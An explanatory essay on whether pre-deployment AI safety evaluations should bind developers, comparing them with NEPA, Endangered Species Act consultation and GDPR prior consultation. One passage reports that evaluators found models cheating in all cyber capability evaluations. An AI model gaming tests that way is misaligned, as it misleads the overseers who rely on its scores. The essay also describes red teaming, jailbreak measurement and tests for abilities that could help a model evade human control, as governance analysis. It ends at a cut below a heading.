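# Should pre-deployment AI safety evaluations bind developers or only advise them?

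## What it means for a safety evaluation to bind or to advise

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it. Government institutes and private firms now run such tests on many frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). In most countries, the developer may lawfully release the model whatever the testers find. Such findings are advisory, meaning that whoever receives them may lawfully ignore them. A binding finding legally stops the release, permits it or sets conditions on it.

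Governments used both advisory and binding reviews long before AI safety evaluations existed. A US federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, but it may approve the project even if the study finds that it would do damage. A drug company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Much of the evidence on how AI evaluations would work under either rule comes from the records of these older reviews.

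### What the tests measure and who runs them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models but has no power to stop a release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists what it tests: skill at attacking computer systems, knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to work for long stretches without human help, abilities such as self-replication that could help a model evade human control, the strength of safeguards against misuse, and effects on society such as emotional dependence.

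AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) sets out evaluation methods that range from cheap to expensive. The cheapest are sets of questions that software marks automatically. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, human experts try to get dangerous help from the model or get round its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools. In one such study, AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

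A finding is usually a score with a list of caveats. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The testers estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, they could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models were breaking into a better-secured network in every completed run. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so that result does not describe the publicly available versions.

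Someone has to decide how much risk 3 in 10 represents before numbers like these can count as a pass or a fail, ideally by setting in advance a threshold of ability that calls for some action. In 2024 AISI described such thresholds as a goal it was still working towards.

Developers, private evaluators and governments all produce findings, but they do not always measure the same thing. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get past safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among private evaluators, and describes participation as voluntary and confined to a few developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though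 the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two companies' results are compatible because OpenAI measured how often the safeguards hold, while Irregular measured what an attacker could do with the model.

UK AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. It is housed in NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models whose developers had first reduced or removed the safeguards. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary. UK AISI has written that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. In a summary of UK AISI's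 approach, the trade association techUK (2024) wrote that the decision to release stays with the developer.

### Submitting to a test and obeying its result

Whether a developer must submit a model for testing is a separate question from whether it must obey the result. People often confuse the two, partly because "voluntary" can answer either one. A law that makes testing mandatory may require only that the developer hand over the model and wait, even though it sounds like a veto. For example, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). That requirement does not by itself oblige them to follow the auditor's advice. Conversely, a company could volunteer for a review and agree by contract to hold the model back if it does badly.

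*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, scores red teaming and pre-deployment assessment separately from binding powers such as approval requirements, compulsory mitigation, suspension and withdrawal. The distinction matters because governments have built far more capacity to evaluate AI than to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the European Union and nineteen countries outside the US and China. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds.

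Developers can also face pressure to comply without a legal requirement. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the current US framework, though formally voluntary, may prove close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### The range of legal effects

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model, Lark 4, on 1 June. An evaluator has the model for two weeks in May. Lark 4 takes over a small simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts, and one tester gets round its safeguards in two days. What happens next depends on the legal effect of these findings. The possibilities run roughly from least to most constraining for Larkfield.

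With private advice, the evaluator reports its findings only to Larkfield. Larkfield may fix the safeguards or release Lark 4 unchanged on 1 June, and no outsider will know that it was warned. The one advantage is that a company with no fear of publicity may share more with the evaluator, such as a version without safeguards or details of how its monitoring works.

Larkfield is legally just as free to release the model unchanged if the advice is published. But its customers, its insurers and the newspapers can then read about the 4 in 10, so doing so may hurt the company. But publishing an exact account of how the tester beat the safeguards would show others how to do the same, and UK AISI withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

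A duty to respond legally requires a developer to answer a finding with reasons, but not to obey it. Larkfield must state in writing, by a set date, that it has fixed the weakness, that it will fix it, or that it will not and why. It can lawfully answer that it considers the risk acceptable and still release Lark 4 on 1 June. But if something goes wrong, a journalist, a legislator or a court can return to the reason Larkfield gave.

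Deemed clearance, a rule that lets an activity go ahead unless the reviewer objects by a deadline, is the first effect on this list that can stop the release. Larkfield files its papers on 1 May, and the reviewer has 30 days. An objection on day 29 blocks Lark 4. If the reviewer has not objected when the time runs out, the release is lawful, even if the reviewer was short of staff or its experts are still arguing over what 4 in 10 means.

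A reviewer with the power to set conditions can approve a release subject to them. Larkfield may have to fix the flaw that the tester found, or sell Lark 4 only to vetted security firms for the first three months, and a release that breaches those conditions is unlawful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate" of this kind, where a regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising deployment.

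Affirmative approval bars an activity until the reviewer approves it. Lark 4 cannot be released on 1 June, or any other day, without the reviewer's signature. The understaffed reviewer who let the model through under deemed clearance now delays it, perhaps for months, even though the evidence is the same.

Withdrawal after release is the last power in time, but not necessarily the strongest. Two months after launch, outside researchers find a way to make Lark 4 succeed in 9 attempts out of 10, and the reviewer orders Larkfield to take it off the market. The order works if customers reach the model through Larkfield's own computers, but not if Larkfield has published the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), because nobody can recall the copies. A government can combine this power with any of the other effects, including a purely advisory test before release.

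At any of these steps, the reviewer may delegate part of its work to the reviewed company or to a body the company pays. For example, Larkfield's own engineers, or a firm Larkfield hires, might run the network test, and the official reviewer would read their report. Delegation saves the reviewer time and provides expertise it may not have, but it also means that people with a stake in the result produce the evidence.

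### Trigger, deadline and burden of proof

A veto has no effect if the model never reaches the reviewer or reaches it too late. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that the voluntary US framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

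The trigger consists of the condition that brings a project or product under review and the party who decides whether that condition is met. If the law covers only "major new models" and lets Larkfield decide which models qualify, the company can avoid review by renaming Lark 4 as Lark 3.9. Letting an official decide prevents this but raises a different worry. Under the executive order behind the US framework, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark. Iris Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one office both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check.

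A trigger tied to the release of a new model can also miss changes made after the model's first version. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. It also solved a second simulation that no model had solved before.

Deadlines limit which tests are possible. AISI's 2024 account says that quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard evaluation takes one to two weeks of testing, and the deepest work, with full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks. A reviewer with ten days therefore cannot do the deepest work, however strong its legal powers. Schwab and colleagues note that evaluators report getting days rather than weeks. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation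 and Cybersecurity*, the American window is up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases.

The burden of proof determines whether a model is released when the evidence is unclear. If the reviewer must show that Lark 4 is dangerous, 4 successes in 10 against an undefended simulation will probably not be enough to stop its release. The same result would block release if Larkfield had to show that the model is safe. The release-gate proposal puts the burden on the company, since a model that the tests do not show to be acceptably safe goes back for more work. The burden of proof could matter more for AI than for most products, because testers cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do, and AISI judged in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe. If most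 results are ambiguous, the burden of proof may affect more release decisions than the reviewer's veto does.

### Five questions for any system of review

Drug approval and environmental assessment seem to have little in common, but five questions provide a way to compare them with each other and with AI model testing.

1. Did findings change decisions? The test is whether a company or agency did something that it would not have done anyway. This is harder to establish than it sounds, because a developer that expects a review may fix a problem before the reviewer ever sees it, and the fix leaves no trace in the reviewer's files.

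2. Who decided whether review happened? The answer lies partly in the legal trigger and partly in practice: how many projects went through without review, and whether their owners had arranged matters so that they would.

3. What did review cost in delay? Time spent on examination counts, and so does time spent waiting for an examiner. Delay can do harm of its own when the product is useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them.

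4. What happened under political or commercial pressure? A reviewer may do well for years on routine cases and then meet a minister who wants a particular answer, or a company with a great deal of money riding on a launch date.

5. How often was the reviewer wrong? A miss passes something dangerous; a false alarm stops something safe. Misses tend to come to light, because someone gets hurt. False alarms mostly stay hidden, since a product that never reaches the market has no chance to prove itself harmless. AI tests are open to both errors. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can earn a model a score that its skill does not justify. The institute also found that raising the cap on the computing power a model may use during a test changes its measured ability, so a reviewer with a small budget may pass a model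 that a well-funded attacker could put to much worse use.

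## Environmental impact statements in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects that they build, fund or approve. Agencies do not have to follow the findings, but a project's opponents can sue if an agency does the study badly. Any estimate of what the findings achieved has to separate their influence from that of the lawsuits.

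### From proposal to decision

A "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment requires an environmental impact statement. The agency that wants to act decides whether the effects are significant, and therefore how thorough the review will be. For types of project it has already judged harmless, it uses a categorical exclusion and does no detailed study. When it is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), quoting the statute, describes this as a "concise public document" that supports either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to write the much longer impact statement.

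Few projects require a full environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, estimated in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that categorical exclusions and environmental assessments account for about 99% of reviews.

The Uinta Basin Railway went through a full environmental review, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). In 2020, seven Utah counties applied to the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railroads, to build an 88-mile line that would carry crude oil out of a remote basin. The Board published a draft statement that October, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, published in August 2021, ran to more than 3,600 pages and described significant harm to wetlands,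 land use and recreation. The Board still approved the railway that December because it judged that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the damage.

A statement has to cover the project's foreseeable effects, the harm it would unavoidably cause, and the feasible alternatives. For decades, government-wide regulations also required an agency to discuss any responsible opposing view in its final statement and respond to it. The agency waited at least 30 days after publishing the final statement before issuing a record of decision.

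### How the courts separated procedure from outcome

NEPA does not mention lawsuits, and scholars still argue about whether Congress expected judges to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, settled the matter in practice in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Under new rules at the Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, an environmental statement would accompany each licence application, but the board that held the hearings would not consider environmental issues unless somebody raised them. The court thought this made a mockery of the act, since the board could ignore the statement, and wrote that Congress had not meant to create "a paper tiger". It held that the act gave agencies some flexibility in how they protected the environment but required them to follow its procedures strictly.

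The same opinion still allowed courts to reverse a decision whose outcome "clearly gave insufficient weight to environmental values". The Supreme Court removed most of that power in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980). The federal housing department had chosen a site in Manhattan for low-income housing after considering alternatives, which it rejected partly because switching would cause delay. An appeals court thought that environmental factors, including the crowding of low-income housing into one area, should have decided the question. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a court may not interfere with its choice.

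The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* in 1989. The Forest Service had proposed to allow a ski resort with 16 lifts on a mountain in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department warned that the herd could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service estimated the likely loss at 15%, summarised the state's higher figure in its statement, and decided to issue the permit. The Court ruled that the Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it had expected to lose the whole herd. It wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" action but not "unwise" action. The Court also held that an agency must discuss ways of reducing the harm but need not adopt a complete plan to reduce it.

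The game department had no power to stop the resort, but its warning had some effect. The regional forester told staff to identify and carry out measures to limit the damage, and made the permit conditional on an agreement with the state and the county about those measures.

The 2025 railway case weakened the procedural duty too. The D.C. Circuit had thrown out the Board's approval because the 3,600 pages did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. All eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse, three of them for narrower reasons. The Court told judges to defer to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, and said that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects. It also said that a flawed statement does not necessarily void an approval, unless there is reason to think a better statement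 might have led the agency to refuse. Opponents who found a gap in a statement used to have a good chance of stopping work until the agency filled it, but now they may also have to argue that filling it could change the agency's decision.

### The rules since 2023

Congress had already limited most statements to 150 pages, excluding appendices, in a 2023 amendment. The amendment also gives agencies two years to finish a statement, though they can extend the deadline, and lets a project's sponsor draft it under the agency's supervision.

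The Council on Environmental Quality has since rescinded the government-wide regulations. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump directed the Council to propose doing so. It issued an interim rule in February 2025 and a final one on 8 January 2026, according to its page *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Council's power to bind other agencies rested on a 1977 executive order, and after Trump revoked that order, the Council concluded that it had no authority to keep the regulations.

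The statute still applies, and each agency now follows its own procedures. Another law firm, Venable (2026), notes that many agencies have issued these procedures as non-binding guidance, which a later administration can change more easily than a regulation. Opponents who sue over a skipped step may therefore have fewer binding rules to cite. The duty to answer opposing views was in the Council's regulations, so whether it survives now depends largely on the agency.

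### Time and length

The best figures on delay come from the Council on Environmental Quality, which measured the time from the public notice that opens a review to the final statement for 1,903 final statements from 2010 to 2024. The median was 3.2 years for statements finished between 2010 and 2018, and 2.8 years for those finished from 2019 to 2024. In 2024 it was 2.2 years, and agencies completed 41% of that year's statements within two years. Factors other than the new deadline probably caused much of the improvement, because the median had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021.

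Review times varied widely around these medians. Agencies finished 118 statements in a year or less, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The figures include time when work had stopped, such as when the applicant changed the plans or ran out of money, so they do not measure how long the analysis itself took. They also exclude reviews that an agency cancelled, including any that ended because the developer gave up after years of waiting. Those delays may be the most expensive kind.

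People who study permitting disagree about how much of the delay NEPA causes. An analyst at the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, concluded that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late. The Council's data give this view a little support. Agencies had to wait only 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months, so something other than the study was delaying them at that stage.

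Statements also grew longer. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, reports that the median length reached 490 pages in 2016, above the historical median of 397, but fell to 312 in 2019.

### Accuracy and influence

*Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but the low error rate is less impressive than it sounds because many were so vague that a wide range of outcomes would have fitted them. A forecast of "some decline in water quality", for example, is hard to prove wrong. The audit also could not cover projects that agencies had dropped, so it could not detect whether any were dropped over predicted harms that would not have occurred.

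Serge Taylor argued in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, that even a vague or mediocre forecast can change a project if somebody has to think about the problem to write it. To produce impact statements, both agencies had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists, who worked alongside the engineers and foresters and could object to a plan while it was still easy to change. Taylor thought the specialists also needed pressure from outside the agency. Their objections carried more weight when outside groups were ready to attack a weak statement, because a manager who ignored the agency's own biologist might have to defend that decision in court.

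In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), Bradley Karkkainen thought that agencies' wish to avoid a full environmental impact statement might do more for the environment than the statements themselves. For example, if a planned road would cross a wetland, the agency can move the road or promise to restore wetland elsewhere. It can then argue that the remaining effects are not significant, issue a finding of no significant impact and avoid years of work. Lawyers call this a "mitigated" finding.

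If that is right, counting the projects that changed after a final statement would miss most of NEPA's effect. But this kind of influence is very hard to verify. Agencies seldom checked whether the promised mitigation worked or was even carried out, and they have an obvious reason to overstate a promise that saves them two or three years. The incentive to redesign projects also depends on the full statement being slow, expensive and open to challenge in court, so the reforms since 2023, which aim to make statements cheaper and legally safer for agencies, could weaken it.

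### The Environmental Protection Agency as outside reviewer

In most of these cases the agency that wrote the statement also made the decision, which is like an AI developer testing its own model. The closest parallel to an outside AI evaluator is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews other agencies' statements. Section 309 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970, requires the EPA to publish written comments on them. Until 2018 the EPA also gave each draft two grades, one for the project's likely harm and one for the quality of the analysis.

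If the EPA finds a project environmentally unsatisfactory, it must by law refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality. The Council can mediate between the agencies, publish recommendations or pass the dispute to the President. Neither the Council nor the EPA can stop the project.

Agencies have made only about thirty referrals since the 1970s, some of them from agencies other than the EPA, compared with 1,903 impact statements from 2010 to 2024 alone. One explanation is that the EPA and the agency proposing the project usually settle their differences between the draft and the final statement, because no agency wants a public quarrel in front of the White House. Another is that the EPA also avoids such quarrels, because its head serves the same President as the head of the other agency and a failed referral would lose it goodwill.

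The Keystone XL pipeline shows how the EPA's comments could affect a review without a referral. In 2010 the EPA gave the State Department's draft statement on the pipeline its lowest grade for analysis, and the State Department issued a supplementary draft the next year. The EPA still had objections to the new version. Its criticism led to more study and gave the pipeline's opponents an official document to quote, but the State Department kept control of the decision. Nobody has measured how often the EPA's comments led an agency to change a project rather than just expand its statement, so the rarity of referrals is weak evidence for either explanation.

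The EPA has a legal right to see every statement, a duty to publish its view and a formal route for escalating disputes, which give it an advantage over a body such as UK AISI. But it mostly reviews another agency's analysis, whereas an AI evaluator can run its own tests on the model.

*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed part 1504 of the Council's regulations, among other parts. Part 1504 set the procedure and deadlines for referrals. The duty to refer remains in the statute.

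### The Endangered Species Act as a binding comparison

Many of the same projects also fall under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which does restrict what an agency may decide. Section 7 forbids federal agencies to do anything likely to "jeopardize the continued existence" of a listed species or to destroy its critical habitat. An agency whose project may affect a listed species must consult an expert body, either the Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most marine species and salmon.

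Ya-Wei Li, a lawyer at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, described the consultation process to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017). Consultation starts informally and ends there if the expert body agrees that the project is unlikely to harm the species. Otherwise the experts have 135 days to write a biological opinion. If they find jeopardy, they must look for an economically and technically feasible alternative that avoids it. If there is none, the project cannot lawfully proceed unless a special committee grants an exemption. By 2017 that committee had met three times and granted two exemptions.

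The prohibition was strict, but Congress could override it. The Tennessee Valley Authority had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists found a small fish, the snail darter, in the river it would flood. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the dam, although the government had already spent tens of millions of dollars on it. Congress then created the exemption committee. After the committee refused to exempt Tellico, Congress passed a special provision in 1979 that let the Authority finish the dam.

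A biological opinion is formally only advice, and the agency that receives it makes the final decision. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon sued over an opinion that called for higher water levels in two reservoirs. The Court rejected the government's argument that the opinion was just advice to another agency. An agency that followed the opinion was legally protected if its project killed some of the fish, and an agency that ignored it could face penalties, so the opinion was close to binding in practice. The EPA's comments are also written advice from one agency to another, but an agency that ignores them faces embarrassment rather than legal liability.

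*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (2015), by Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. According to Li's testimony, more than 92% ended informally, after a median of 13 days. Formal consultations took a median of 62 days, and a fifth of them ran past the 135-day limit. Only two consultations ended in a finding of jeopardy or habitat destruction, and no project was stopped because of such a finding.

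Neither finding stopped the activity it concerned, but both changed how it was carried out. The Forest Service revised a plan for dropping fire retardant on national forests, and the experts then withdrew their objection. Under the other finding, a California water project could continue if its operators adopted measures to protect a small fish called the delta smelt. High Country News reports that these measures at times meant less irrigation water for farmers.

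The result could mean that agencies knew what the Service would reject and designed their projects accordingly, in which case the veto worked so well that the Service rarely needed to use it. It could also mean that the Service had become unwilling to use its veto.

Li's testimony contains some evidence for deterrence. In 2013 the Army Corps of Engineers drew up a conservation plan for three listed species on the lower Mississippi. Five months later it committed to those measures as part of a consultation on flood control and navigation, and the Service found no jeopardy. A tally of jeopardy findings would not capture the Corps's commitment.

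The change over time is harder to explain that way. An earlier study covered 73,560 consultations by the same Service from 1987 to 1991. About 2,000 were formal, 350 jeopardy findings were issued, and 18 projects ended because of the law. Two consultations produced 63% of the jeopardy findings. Excluding those two leaves about 130, or roughly 6.5% of formal consultations. In the later period the rate was 2 in 6,829, or 0.03%. Agencies surely learned something in twenty years, but to explain a fall that large, they would have had to learn how to avoid nearly every jeopardy finding.

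A comparison with the marine agency is more informative, because it enforces the same law against many of the same federal agencies. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, examined its consultations from 2000 to 2017. Of 4,934 formal consultations, 72 (1.5%) ended in jeopardy findings. That rate was about fifty times the Fish and Wildlife Service's, and it did not fall over the period. Again, no project was stopped, because the experts always found an alternative. Part of the gap must come from differences in the species and activities involved, since fisheries and pesticide approvals accounted for many of the marine findings. But if deterrence alone explained the Fish and Wildlife Service's low rate, the marine agency's rate should have been similarly low.

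Li, who would have liked to show that the law was working smoothly, did not believe that deterrence explained everything either. He told the subcommittee that budget cuts, workload and political pressure might be leading the Fish and Wildlife Service to approve projects that it should have changed further. When the 2015 study came out, Common Dreams (2015) quoted him asking why the Service had "virtually ceased" finding that any project threatened a species. Most likely, deterrence and negotiation dealt with most ordinary projects, and the Service was also reluctant to say no in hard cases. The data do not show how much each contributed, because nobody checked whether the species did better as a result.

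Evans and colleagues also compared the conclusion each agency proposed about a species with the one that outside marine experts later reached. The two agreed 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the agency had usually underestimated the harm. In 22 consultations, the agency thought its project would not harm a species, but the experts concluded that it would put the species' survival at risk. The researchers had ties to Defenders of Wildlife, which wants a strong law, and they assumed that the experts were right. Still, self-assessment alone would have let the project through without a full analysis in these 22 cases, which is a reason to want an independent reviewer whether or not its findings bind.

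### Lawsuits, delay and findings

A NEPA finding has no comparable prohibition behind it, so its legal force had to come from the courts, where agencies usually won. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals-court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) and found that agencies won about 80% of them. But the average case ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. A lawsuit can therefore ruin a project developer who has loan payments to make or a construction season to meet, even if the government eventually wins.

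Lawsuits over environmental review can delay projects for years. *NEPA, Tipping and the Siting of Low-Income Public Housing* reports that an injunction had blocked the Manhattan housing project since 1975, and that the dispute produced six court decisions in almost six years before the Supreme Court cleared the way. For the Utah railway, the Board took only about ten months to go from a draft statement to a final one. The railway was approved in December 2021 and won in court in May 2025, but construction had still not begun.

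Agencies reacted to the risk of lawsuits, and not always in ways that helped the environment. The U.S. Supreme Court blamed intrusive judges for the length of modern statements, arguing that agencies afraid of lawsuits took longer and wrote more. This is plausible, though the Court offered no measurements. The R Street Institute found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. This might mean that thorough work protects an agency, or equally that logging attracts more organised opposition than road building.

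Delay is also a poor substitute for a veto because it depends on whether someone nearby has the money and motive to sue, rather than on whether the project is harmful. Opponents have used NEPA against wind farms and solar plants as well as oil railways, and in Manhattan against homes for poor families. Litigation thus produced what the first section calls false alarms, which no reviewer had raised.

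The findings had some influence of their own. The forester in Washington State attached conditions that the law did not require, and Taylor's biologists won arguments inside their agencies. But the two best-documented ways NEPA changed projects, early redesign and the authority of in-house specialists, both depended on managers' fear of what would happen if the agency got the study wrong. Most of the act's force seems to have come from lawsuits and the threat of them, and the findings seem to have mattered most where that threat gave people a reason to read them.

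The changes of 2025 and 2026 will test this. Courts now defer more to agencies, and many agencies have replaced binding procedures with guidance, but the basic duty to study a project remains. If the findings are enough to persuade people, agencies should keep moving roads and restoring wetlands about as often as before. If agencies made such changes mainly because they feared lawsuits, mitigated findings should become rarer or contain weaker commitments. Under the two-year deadline, most statements that agencies began after the railway ruling will be due from mid-2027 onward.

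## Prior consultation under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018, also makes organisations study the risks of their own projects. A company or public body that wants to use personal data in a risky way must assess the project first, and must consult the national data protection authority if it concludes that a high risk remains. The authority replies with advice and, unlike the Environmental Protection Agency, can also ban the project. The UK kept nearly the same rules after it left the EU.

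### From self-assessment to written advice

Article 35 of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires a data protection impact assessment for any project likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, such as large-scale use of health records or systematic monitoring of a public place. The organisation describes the project, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and safeguards. It does not have to publish the assessment or send it to anyone. It must check the project against the assessment at least when the risk changes.

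Article 36 requires consultation when the assessment shows that a project would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce the risk. Read literally, that covers almost every project that needed an assessment, but regulators read it more narrowly. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* guidance says that an organisation must consult when its safeguards cannot deal with the risks it has found and a high risk remains.

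Suppose a supermarket chain wants cameras that compare shoppers' faces with a list of suspected shoplifters. The chain must write an assessment, which will probably identify a high risk that staff will throw out innocent people. It then plans to have an employee check every match and to delete all other faces immediately. If the chain judges that the risk is still high with these safeguards, it must send its assessment to the data protection authority before switching on the cameras. Otherwise, it can switch them on without telling the authority.

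An authority that thinks the project would break the Regulation has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take another six if the case is complex. These periods pause while it waits for information it has requested. The research service of the German Bundestag calls the eight weeks a compromise between the authority's need for time to study the assessment and the organisation's wish not to wait.

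If the authority does not respond in that time, the chain can go ahead, but under the Regulation's preamble the authority can still intervene later and even prohibit the project. The chain therefore has less certainty than it would if silence counted as approval.

### Advice from a body that can also say no

The authority's binding powers are in Article 58. It can warn an organisation that a planned project is likely to break the law, order changes, or impose a temporary or permanent ban. It can use these powers at any time, whether or not the organisation has consulted it. An organisation that fails to assess a project or consult the authority when required can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is twice as high.

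Article 36 does not oblige the supermarket chain to follow the advice, or even to answer it. But the advice means that the authority considers the project illegal, and the authority can turn that opinion into an order. The advice is similar to the biological opinions in *Bennett v. Spear*, which were formally advisory but risky for agencies to ignore. The authority must tie any ban to a breach of data protection law, so it cannot stop a project merely because the project is dangerous in some other way.

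Authorities have used the power against major AI products. OpenAI had not gone through prior consultation when the Italian authority temporarily barred it from processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

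How much a company fears the sanction depends on its regulator. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR in 2024/25 and only two fines, according to Erdos's *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. The ICO's formal reprimands fell from 31 to 9. A British company deciding whether to consult could reasonably have expected little to happen if it didn't.

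### Thirty consultations in five years

The best usage figures come from the UK, and were made public only through freedom-of-information requests. In reply to one, the ICO (2023) listed the impact assessments organisations had submitted under Article 36.

| Period | Assessments submitted |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 to March 2019 | 4 |
| 2019/20 | 3 |
| 2020/21 | 10 |
| 2021/22 | 4 |
| 2022/23 | 6 |
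| April to mid-October 2023 | 3 |

That is 30 in almost five and a half years, or about one every two months, in a country where more than a million organisations pay the ICO's data protection fee.

Even this may overstate the number of cases that met the legal test. In an earlier reply, the ICO (2023) counted only four consultations in 2022/23 in which the organisation had found a high risk it could not reduce, while the table shows six submissions for that year. The other two organisations may have consulted out of caution.

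The same reply shows why outsiders cannot tell whether the advice did any good. The requester had asked for the assessments and the ICO's responses. The ICO withheld them all, even their titles, because its staff commit a criminal offence if they disclose information about an identifiable business without lawful authority. Because the advice is private, a company that ignored a damning opinion would have had to answer only to the ICO.

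No comparable count for the whole EU appears to exist. National annual reports are a poor substitute because "consultation" has several meanings in them. The Irish authority answers hundreds of questions a year from companies and public bodies, mostly informally. Governments must also consult their authorities about draft laws under a different paragraph of Article 36, and the UK government's *Guidance on the application of Article 36(4)* distinguishes that duty from the one that applies to risky projects. The French authority, the CNIL, likewise gives many opinions on draft decrees that are unrelated to a company's residual risk.

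Germany divides the supervision of companies among its states, so it has no single figure either. The *54. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz*, from Hesse's data protection commissioner, has a separate heading for one prior consultation, on real-time biometric identification. It appears among the police and security cases, so it may fall under the EU's separate rules for police data. The UK's numbers may not be typical, because the ICO rarely punishes anyone, but there is no sign of a country where companies consult in large numbers.

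### Why so few projects reach the authority

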